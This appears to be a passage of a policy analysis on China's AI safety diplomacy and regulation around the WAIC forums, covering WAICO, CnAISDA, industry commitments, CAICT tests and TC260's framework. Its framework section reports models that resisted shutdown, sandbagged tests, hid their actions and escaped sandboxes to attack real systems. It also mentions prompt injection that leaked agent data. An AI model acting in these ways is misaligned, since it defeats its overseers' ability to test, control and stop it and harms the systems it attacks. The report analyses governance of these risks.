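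The laboratory also had its own reasons for the work. In the collection by Graylin and colleagues, Paul Triolo argues that an institution that trains large models gains expertise and data that outside testers can't easily get, including the models' internal activations and versions saved during training. The laboratory had already built OpenCompass, a platform that runs hundreds of benchmarks. With these tools, government support and a director who cared about safety, it could have produced SafeWork without attending the forums.

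WAIC probably affected the schedule for SafeWork-R1. The paper is dated 24 July 2025, two days before the conference opened, and a fixed date with a large audience gives a team a reason to finish its work. One could call that a small contribution to the research, but it does not mean that the idea, the money or the people came from the conference.

### A monitor for frontier risks

Concordia AI released the second version of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform at WAIC in 2026. The platform's first report had covered the third quarter of 2025, so this work also continued between conferences.

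The first version tracked models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score based on existing benchmarks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of the results. The most worrying models are capable but have weak safeguards, so the platform highlights models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. If model A scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, and model B scores 70 and 60, B drops out because A is more capable and less safe. Most of the models that remained were reasoning models, which were far more capable than others but no safer.

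Over the preceding year, the highest risk index on record rose by 31 per cent for cyberattack, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. This measure can never fall, because it changes only when a riskier model sets a new record. It is reasonable for tracking the worst case, since an attacker needs only one model, but it is of little use for judging the average. The trends for individual developers were more mixed. Claude and GPT models stayed at low risk throughout, while the indices for DeepSeek and Qwen rose and then fell for cyberattack, biology and chemistry.

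The biology results show why Concordia AI was concerned. Four models did better than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Yet on one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 per cent of models refused more than four-fifths, and 35 per cent refused fewer than one-fifth. A company can also block dangerous requests with a separate filter, but that doesn't protect an open-weight model once somebody has downloaded it.

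Loss of control is much harder to score. The platform relies partly on an honesty benchmark, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or intentions to its supervisors. Only four models scored above 80 on it, and 30 per cent scored below 50. Dishonesty is a sensible warning sign, but a model that lies to please users would not necessarily resist a shutdown, and an honest model could still do damage by openly pursuing the wrong goal.

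According to The Cognitive Revolution, the platform now covers 47 models and has added manipulation as a fifth area. These additions may explain part of the "severalfold" rise in risk indices that Concordia AI announced in August 2026. Labenz reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have the best combination of capability and safety, and that most of the gap between American and Chinese models disappears when these two companies are excluded. Anthropic sponsors his podcast, but Adam Gleave of FAR.AI also found that the two companies came first when he tested how easily people could break models' safeguards.

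The monitor also shows that a Chinese organisation can publish unflattering results about Chinese models, in both languages, without apparent difficulty. It is a more lasting contribution than the launch event because other researchers can use its scores even if they have never been to WAIC.

Researchers presented at least one piece of work in Shanghai before publishing it. At an event alongside WAIC 2026, Labenz saw a presentation about large models made up of many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. The presenters proposed concentrating dangerous knowledge in a few experts, which a developer could then switch off or remove. If this works, a company could delete those experts before releasing an open-weight model, and users would have to retrain the model to get the knowledge back. An American team working with Anthropic had published a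 similar idea that month. Labenz later searched for the Chinese paper in English and Chinese but couldn't find it.

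## What diplomatic use did the Chinese government make of the forums?

Every WAIC since 2024 has produced an official document about how the world should govern AI. These documents have become more formal, going from a declaration by the city of Shanghai to a treaty between governments. Their safety provisions have stayed general, and none is known to require anyone to test a model or report an accident.

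| Year | Product | Issued by | States that signed | Safety provisions | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Shanghai Declaration | City of Shanghai | None named | One part of five, mostly on data, crime and disinformation | None |
| 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | WAIC | None named | One point of 13, with related provisions in others | None |
| 2025 | Proposal for a world AI organisation | Premier Li Qiang | None yet | A general aim of beneficial AI | None |
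| 2026 | Agreement founding WAICO | The founding governments | 29, later 38 | Safe AI as a general aim | Consultation, with no compulsory arbitration |

### A declaration without signatories

Shanghai released the Shanghai Declaration on 4 July 2024, according to China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024). The full text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), lists many things that "we" agree to but doesn't name any state that joined. It ends with a hope for "positive responses" from governments and others, so a country that ignored it would not be breaking a commitment.

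The second of the five parts covers safety, starting with data security and privacy. It encourages each country to write laws that suit its own conditions and to base tests on the level of risk. It calls for AI that people can review, monitor and trace, and promises joint action against hacking, disinformation and terrorists' use of AI. Loss of control does not appear, although a phrase about human "decision-making and supervision" comes close.

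Andrew Yao was much blunter at the WAIC opening ceremony the same day. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), quotes his warning that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species. He added that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

The Declaration is more specific about what developing countries and Chinese exporters might want. It supports a bigger voice for developing countries, the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, and every country's right to develop the technology in its own way. It opposes technical barriers, presumably including American limits on chip exports. *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance* (Cai, 2024) traces the text, which carries the city's name, to the central government's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched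 a few weeks before the Bletchley summit.

### An action plan and a proposal

A year later, WAIC published the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), available in full from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In point 10, on safety, the plan proposes timely risk assessments, a system for testing AI, sharing information about threats, and emergency responses. It also proposes more research, including on interpretability, and a way to trace AI services so that they are harder to misuse.

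Some safety provisions appear under other headings. Point 5 includes safety guidelines for open-source communities, and point 12 includes "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's test results, so a developer could, for example, test a model in Shanghai and then offer it in Singapore without repeating the test.

Singapore would first have to know what the Shanghai testers asked and how they scored the answers, and would also want to check that its own testers got the same results. The two sides could learn a lot about each other's methods this way, even if they never recognised each other's tests. The plan lists these platforms, along with joint laboratories and training, as a form of help for developing countries. A country with few testers of its own might in practice adopt the standards of the country helping it.

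Concordia AI could not find a government body responsible for carrying out the plan. The Shanghai government's *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025* (2025) lists the plan as one of five initiatives launched at the opening. The others were a governance centre, a collection of case studies about Chinese AI abroad, an open-source initiative, and MAZU, an early warning system for natural disasters. At a safety workshop during the conference, "early warning" referred to dangers from AI itself, so it is another phrase to check in accounts of WAIC.

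Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation at the same ceremony. Official media listed three goals for it: cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and coordinated governance. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, said the organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

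Xi Jinping took the proposal to a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that autumn. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States skipped the leaders' part of that summit. Xi could therefore present China as the champion of cooperation without an American president there to answer him.

### The founding of WAICO

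Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists signatories from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, among others. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, about 80 countries and international organisations sent representatives to WAIC's High-Level Meeting that week, compared with just over 30 at the ministerial meeting in 2025.

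Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed at the end of July. By 12 August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was citing 38 founding states. None belonged to the G7 or the European Union.

Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist, described the terms in the newspaper Kommersant that September, based on the text that Russia's foreign ministry published. Each member has one vote in a council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. If all 38 founders joined and voted, 26 votes would pass a decision and 13 could block it, so China would have no formal veto. However, the headquarters is in Shanghai, and Sytnik noted that equal votes don't give members an equal part in preparing decisions.

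WAICO deals only with civilian uses of AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists safe and ethical AI and wider access to the technology among WAICO's objectives. Members settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. The organisation intends to help coordinate technical standards, but it has no permanent, independent body of scientists.

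Sytnik is also concerned about WAICO's funding. If the council approves, WAICO can accept voluntary contributions from governments, companies and individuals on top of its annual fees. It has no limit on the share of funding one donor can provide and no compulsory public register of gifts. An AI company could in principle pay for much of the organisation that coordinates standards for its products, although no such gift is known.

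After signing, governments still had to ratify or formally accept the agreement. China was the first to ratify it, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026), published on 9 November. The broadcaster Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted it on 18 November.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among governance experts on 23 July, a week after the signing. Speakers said WAICO was more about optics than clear commitments, and noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. Their description of the agreement seems fair, but a week was too soon to judge what the organisation would do, and three more African states signed by the end of July.

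WAIC also produced a plan from the central government in 2026. The National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued it on 17 July, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The 2025 plan had lacked this official ownership. The new plan covers eight areas of international cooperation, including data, computing power, open-source development and security governance.

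### CnAISDA's origins

CnAISDA, the association that ran WAIC's safety plenary in 2025, began with experts who were well connected abroad. Singer and colleagues traced its history through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risk since the late 2010s. In 2021, a science ministry advisory body chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". Xi used the same words at WAIC in 2026, according to the official English translation.

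Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023, which gave Chinese experts a model to copy. At the BAAI Conference in June 2024, Chinese and Western participants held a panel on AI safety. Several Chinese panelists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark's comments raised the possibility of a Chinese institute. Singer and colleagues know of no earlier sign that China might set one up. Synced's account of the conference does not mention the panel.

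That July, the Communist Party's leadership made a "safety supervision and regulation system" for AI one of its goals. Several groups then seemed to compete to become the national institute. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations with almost the same name that CnAISDA later adopted. The association first appeared in Paris in February 2025, at an event hosted by Tsinghua's governance institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

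The government chose a network of existing institutions, so it did not have to choose one over the others. Canada, France and India also built networks, while Britain created a new body with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA gave a Tsinghua address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "Safety" before "Development", the reverse of the order in Chinese.

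Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, which test models from their own countries, it showed few signs of testing Chinese models itself. Several member institutions already ran their own tests and didn't need an association to do so.

A document shared at the Paris launch was much bolder about catastrophic risk than anything WAIC issued that year. It called for scientists and governments to agree on red lines and to set warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also called for the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. WAIC's Action Plan, issued five months later, mentions neither red lines nor catastrophic risk.

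Singer and colleagues had suggested WAIC 2025 as an early test of CnAISDA's influence, to be judged by how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The association got its plenary, but its language does not appear to have reached the conference's main official document, the Action Plan, yet.

More of CnAISDA's published programme is now about testing. At its closed-door evening event in July 2026, Yao introduced Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation of frontier models. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University reports that CnAISDA will continue to promote research on evaluation and the development of safety standards. But the projects presented came from member institutions, and there is no sign that the association tests models itself.

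In 2025, the Geopolitechs newsletter's *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the planned world organisation, WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. CnAISDA still existed alongside WAICO in the summer of 2026, but governments still had to ratify WAICO, so the forecast may only have been early.

### The closed-door meetings

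Concordia AI's 2025 workshop, "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI", brought together people from companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations in Asia, Europe and the Americas. Concordia AI published the list of hosts but no conclusions.

Planning for AI emergencies suits a private meeting. If a Chinese laboratory discovered that one of its models had copied itself to computers abroad, its staff would have to decide whom to call in another country and how to warn them without revealing how the model works. This is much easier if the people involved have already met and agreed on what counts as an emergency. A workshop can help with that, but its participants can't commit their governments to respond.

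The title of CnAISDA's 2026 evening included "Critical Infrastructure", which usually means things like power grids and hospitals, but the published summary is almost entirely about evaluation and standards. Yao named three categories of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people lose the ability to think for themselves. He argued that countries could build trust through open methods and reproducible evaluations. Participants also discussed mutual recognition of standards, the idea in the 2025 Action Plan.

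The foreign guests also included members of Dutch, Singaporean and South Korean delegations, but it is unclear which guests, apart from the embassy officials, worked for a government. The meeting may have been an informal channel between states or just a seminar.

Tsinghua's governance institute held its open forum on the same day. The keynote speaker, UN Development Programme head Alexander De Croo, talked about health care, farming and education in poorer countries, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG. Panelists also discussed safety, and the organisers released a framework for governing AI agents, but the forum's emphasis was on development. Yao gave his warning about loss of control at the closed forum, but Concordia AI's public forum the next morning also dealt directly with agents that escape control.

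### Did the meetings lead to the China–US talks?

In mid-July 2026, China and the United States were preparing for their first official AI talks under President Trump, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Business Times' *Waico* dates the announcement of the dialogue to 26 September and describes the dialogue as a pragmatic attempt to put guardrails around a growing technological contest. Axios reported that the United States had also announced a channel for AI incidents.

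The 2025 workshop dealt with a subject close to an incident channel, and some of the same institutions were involved repeatedly. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, led by Fu Ying, co-hosted both the workshop and CnAISDA's evening event, and has held long-running talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another host of the workshop, has argued for contact between Chinese and American experts since at least 2024.

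There is no public evidence that either meeting influenced the official talks. The governments were already preparing for the talks when CnAISDA held its evening event, so the event can't have been the reason they began. The workshop was early enough to have had an influence, but two rivals with a dangerous technology could easily have thought of an emergency channel without it.

Politics seems to have mattered more. Singer and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that the prospects for official cooperation were limited. The Trump administration emphasised AI's opportunities over its dangers, and some in the United States proposed restricting joint research with China. BAAI, one of CnAISDA's founders, was on the Entity List, which restricts US exports to the organisations it names. Experts had been meeting for years by then without removing any of these obstacles.

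The experts probably contributed most once the two governments wanted to talk, by supplying ideas and people who already knew each other. A negotiator's account could confirm this, as could a delegation list that included workshop regulars.

### What did officials want?

Many of the official products are consistent with an effort to appeal to developing countries. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks China openly used WAIC 2026 to win friends outside the West. She cites the central government's promise of scientific public goods for the Global South and the internet regulator's initiative on AI agents, which has a section on respecting different models of governance. Most countries have no frontier laboratory, so such offers are attractive to them.

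Schaefer also sees a commercial purpose, since the popularity of China's open models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, particularly while the United States offers few cheap, open alternatives. She calls WAICO an attempt to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to bring the Global South onto Chinese systems. She doubts that it is gaining real support and wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she concludes otherwise.

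These documents give more space to access to AI than to safety, and a consultation before the UN's AI dialogue in July 2026 helps explain why. The consultation drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. A country that wants other governments to join its organisation therefore has good reason to start with computers and training.

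The appeal has weaknesses. Costigan notes that China's claim to be a developing country becomes harder to believe as its economic power grows. She also doubts that Beijing would extend its respect for diversity to Taiwan, which is building a language model that uses its own government data and minority languages.

Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions, and they call the association a "passport" to important conversations. This motive explains why CnAISDA first appeared in Paris, with a website in English and a name that put safety first, better than the appeal to developing countries does. The countries with safety institutes wanted a counterpart they could talk to, while many poorer countries were more interested in access to AI.

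Lu says that when Chinese models were far behind, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and were content to regulate applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she says, China has to engage with dangers that worry other countries if it wants to lead credibly. She mentions an appeal for binding red lines that more than 200 people, including prominent AI researchers and former heads of state, had signed the year before. Chinese companies also want to sell AI in markets where people share these concerns.

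The timing is also consistent with real concern, since a government has more reason to worry about a dangerous model once its own companies can build one. Singer and colleagues add that Chinese leaders may worry more about risks that arise at home than about those from foreign products that most citizens can't use. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and the timing alone can't settle the question.

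Chinese leaders have also raised AI safety at domestic meetings, which suggests that the topic is not only for foreign guests. Xi discussed it at some length at a national science and technology conference a few days before WAIC, according to Lu. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. However, leaders publish summaries of these meetings knowing that foreigners will read them.

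Arcesati is more cautious about what the concern is. An essay in the party's leading theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, seems to extend human control of AI to include preserving people's judgment and power. This is closer to Yao's "cognitive erosion" than to the worry about superintelligence that dominates Western debates. Arcesati also can't tell whether the reported plans to restrict foreign access to Chinese models come from a fear of unsafe AI or of losing valuable technology.

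In the discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only after evidence of AGI. Others thought American policy and the latest models had already begun to change policymakers' minds. Both groups could be partly right, since the ministries involved have different jobs. On present evidence, access and influence explain most of what the government put into WAICO. Concern about loss of control is real but explains much less.

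### Cover for the experts

Diplomatic use of the forums can protect safety experts and help them get funding, though a critic might conclude that diplomacy has taken attention that safety research needed. In 2023 a professor who talked about losing control of AI could seem to be repeating a foreign obsession. Once the government wanted China to have a voice on the subject, it needed experts whom Hinton and Bengio would take seriously. Those experts could then meet foreigners, organise events and advise officials as part of a national effort.

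Singer and colleagues support much of this argument. They believe that the experts behind CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophic risk, and that the association gave them a legitimate platform and more political capital. They think its main effect may come through members using this standing in debates about Chinese regulation. A less hopeful view, published in Geopolitechs, is that many academic discussions of AI governance have had little influence on policy.

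The evidence that the forums' diplomatic value brought the experts funding is weaker, because CnAISDA and Chinese safety researchers were still short of money in 2026. That value may help the Shanghai AI Lab or a Tsinghua centre defend its existing budget, but no grant is known to have resulted from a forum. The experts have probably gained more protection and access than funding.

The protection may also come with pressure to agree with official policy. Fu Ying announced CnAISDA abroad with an article that defended open-source models against Bengio's warnings. She accepted that such models might be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness helps others find problems. The argument is respectable, and many Western researchers make it too, but it is also convenient for China, whose companies are among the leading developers of open models.

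Experts are useful to the government only while its diplomacy depends on their talks with other experts. CnAISDA was built around experts, but WAICO consists of a council of governments and a secretariat. If China moves more of its AI diplomacy to WAICO, scientists such as Yao and Xue may have less protection and fewer chances to be heard.

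## Did words on stage change what developers and regulators do?

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu (now Z.ai), endorsed voluntary AI Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT, launched the commitments. A revised version came out at WAIC's safety plenary in July 2025 and is the forums' most direct product for companies.

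### What the companies promised

The companies made six promises in the first version, according to Concordia AI:

- give resources to dedicated safety teams
- test models rigorously, including by red-teaming
- strengthen data security
- protect their software and hardware infrastructure
- be more transparent and allow outside oversight
- advance frontier safety research, particularly on agents and on AI in robots

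In Concordia AI's summary, the promises contain no numbers or deadlines, so a company with two safety staff could claim to have kept the first one. Three Chinese companies had also signed the May 2024 Seoul AI summit commitments, which put more emphasis on thresholds for critical risks, a more demanding kind of promise.

CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing the safety policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. By the time of the plenary, a new website had brief summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about any individual company. A signatory that did nothing would face no penalty, and readers of the website would have trouble identifying it.

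The revised text kept the first five promises. The sixth now covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk situations, but it doesn't define those risks and no longer mentions agents or robots. In a new seventh promise, signatories agree to join international dialogues on safety and share good practice, which a company could arguably do by sending a representative to the next WAIC.

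Five more companies had signed by then, bringing the total to 22. They were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms company ZTE, and the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None is best known for building frontier models, so the additions did little to extend the list to the most important developers.

Concordia AI reports that 13 companies signed a separate set of commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, and that the industry alliance again led the effort. It is unclear what those companies have disclosed since.

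ByteDance's new safety department suggests that the first promise changed little. Seventeen companies had promised to have separate safety teams, yet almost two years later, in October 2026, it was still news that a leading Chinese laboratory had one. The signatories may have counted staff who already worked on security and forbidden content as their safety teams.

### What CAICT's tests found

Test results could be better evidence than promises. ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, describes CAICT's procedure for 2026. Companies register their models, CAICT evaluates them in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publishes results. In the past, the published results have left out the names of most models. Companies can therefore advertise good results, usually without risking their reputations if they do badly.

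In July 2025, CAICT released an evaluation of 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. All three companies had signed the commitments seven months earlier. CAICT rated one model a "controllable" risk, three low, nine medium and two high. Only four models were rated below medium, so at least five of Alibaba's nine were rated medium or high.

The testers had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code, and explain code. They looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as help with malware. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* gives the main figures from the full results, which CAICT published that November.

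When writing code from a description, the models gave non-experts working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted malicious rewriting tasks 53.7 per cent of the time.

These are poor results for companies that had promised rigorous testing, but they don't show how much danger the models added. Concordia AI's summary gives no figure for this marginal risk, which Chris Meserole had asked testers to measure in 2024, so some of the 327 attacks might have been easy to find on the web.

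CAICT's published tests also moved away from frontier risk for a time. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, tested models for desire for power and hostility to humanity, according to ChinAI. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and coding models. That year, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned the WAIC plenary about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The second version of the benchmark, released in February 2026, covers deception, self-awareness, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The first results that year were for agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and most of its testing for frontier risks was still only planned.

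### Loss of control as a "medium-low" priority

On 24 November 2025, CAICT explained its priorities in a 58-page report. CAICT ranks risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority because they are likely and the technology is mature, although the harm is fairly small. Loss of control over AGI gets "medium-low" priority because CAICT considers the possible harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. CAICT still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

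The ranking is debatable even if CAICT is right about the likelihood. Suppose a data leak is almost certain and would cost 1 million yuan, while a loss of control has one chance in 10,000 and would cost 1 trillion. The expected loss is about 1 million yuan from the leak and 100 million from the loss of control. A regulator could still deal with the leak first if it couldn't yet do much about AGI, which may be why CAICT included technological maturity.

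The report came out only four months after Yu's warning but doesn't discuss chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Three days later, the central government published a white paper on arms control that called the risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". The white paper also mentioned a workshop that China had co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The concern therefore reached official policy, but apparently through arms control diplomacy, and there is no sign that WAIC played a part.

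### Two forum speakers in the standards committee

Some speakers have moved from making proposals to drafting standards. On 20 March 2026, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, announced a working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab chairs the group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of four vice-chairs. Both spoke at Concordia AI's forum in 2024. The other vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, and a government centre that evaluates information security.

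At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results. WAIC's Action Plan had proposed such recognition in 2025. His appointment gives him a chance to turn his ideas into standards, but it doesn't show that he got the post because of the forums. He runs a state-backed laboratory that builds and tests models, and Wei helps run the best-known Chinese safety tests, so both were obvious candidates.

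TC260's priorities for 2026 are mostly practical. They include the classification of AI applications by security risk, the maturity of companies' security, humanlike chat services, and personal data. The two priorities most relevant to frontier risk are agents and "safety guardrails".

In January 2025 the committee published a draft plan of 24 existing and future standards, with more to come on loss of control, alignment and agents. It also proposed a guide to building guardrails against loss of control. The safety plenary took place six months later, so it can't have put these subjects on the committee's agenda.

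### What Framework 3.0 contains

TC260's fullest statement on frontier risk is its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which it released on 14 September at the opening of the National Cybersecurity Publicity Week. The Cyberspace Administration guided the work, and one of its technical centres helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. It wants people to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can predict and control. Zheng Nanning gave almost the same warning at WAIC's Main Forum in 2025. The drafters may have known his speech, but by 2026 the idea was common enough that they could have found it elsewhere.

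Xi Jinping's influence is easier to see. One of the framework's principles calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings, emergency response, preventing misuse and keeping AI always under human control. Xi had listed the same things in the same order at WAIC two months earlier. The framework also names WAICO as a platform for international cooperation. These passages are the clearest trace of WAIC in a Chinese policy document, but committees routinely repeat a leader's words, and officials may have been working on the speech and the framework at the same time.

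Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that the first framework, from September 2024, already included frontier risks. Geopolitechs describes one of the framework's extreme scenarios as AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control.

The new framework is more specific about how this might happen. A model trying to finish a task might obtain permissions and outside resources without approval, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box gives examples from industry reports:

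- Some models disabled or rewrote the script that was meant to shut them down.
- Some recognised a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable assessment.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores.

TC260 names no companies, but the last example closely resembles the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The most concrete passages on loss of control therefore draw on experiments and accidents, and would probably have been much the same if nobody had raised the subject at a conference in Shanghai.

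The framework also covers many other problems, including hallucinations and leaked personal data. It even lists foreign export controls among AI's "inherent" safety risks, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

Its appendices are more practical. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reports that TC260 uses five risk levels and explains how to manage an agent throughout its life. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person should approve its riskiest actions, and the operator should withdraw its credentials when it goes out of use. This would limit the damage from a badly behaved agent, as long as it can't steal another agent's credentials.

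### Does the framework bind anyone?

In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls the framework "not mandatory" but expects it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly thought the previous version might give an early view of technical standards and possibly regulation. Geopolitechs suggests that the Cyberspace Administration prefers to keep its influence through these yearly updates rather than through new binding laws.

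Wang Zhiwei, an official at the agency's technical centre, says in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, for back doors in open-source components, and for how well a model's guardrails work. If regulators don't routinely check the guardrails, a company faces little risk in ignoring the advice about them.

The government used the document diplomatically within a day. When journalists asked the foreign ministry about warnings from the American AI industry, its spokesman pointed to the new framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

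A national AI law would be a much stronger sign that the government meant what it said. Zhang Linghan discussed one at the 2024 forum, but in the spring of 2026 it was still unclear whether or when China would pass it. Concordia AI notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but puts no new binding duties on developers.

According to ChinAI's summary of a later interview with Zhang, China's system for regulating frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Another legal scholar, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have the power to suspend the development of AI that threatens human survival. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law yet.

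### Why agents got rules first

Officials have gone furthest on AI agents. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers have to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world.

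The popularity of OpenClaw did more than any conference to speed this up. The open-source agent, in which Chinese researchers later found many vulnerabilities, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry issued a warning through its vulnerability database on 5 February. In March, the cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could make OpenClaw leak data. The Ministry of State Security then published a guide titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a phrase that got more than a million views on one social network. TC260 followed with a draft guide to installing, using and removing the software.

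The agencies were mainly worried about leaks, malicious plug-ins and misunderstood instructions. These problems were already happening, so officials needed little persuasion from Geoffrey Hinton to guard against them. The same protections also help with loss of control, because an operator who can block a hijacked agent can use the same tools on one that misbehaves by itself.

By September, officials were also concerned about foreign models. Wang Lihong of the Cyberspace Administration urged vigilance about frontier models that escape their sandboxes and attack real systems. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure.

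National security policy was already moving in the same direction before there was a plenary on safety. In February 2025, the Politburo held a study session that treated AI risk as a matter of public security, like disasters and food safety. The government's revised emergency plan, from the same month, lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. The forums probably helped officials understand some technical problems, but new products and security policy better explain the timing of the rules.

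### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to his knowledge, Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as a reason for delaying an open release.

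Z.ai also restricted the most sensitive features to vetted security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The company published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, or about nine per project. Two weeks is a short time for volunteers to fix that many flaws. Still, a company gives something up when it accepts a delay in a fast-moving market, which isn't true of most promises made at WAIC.

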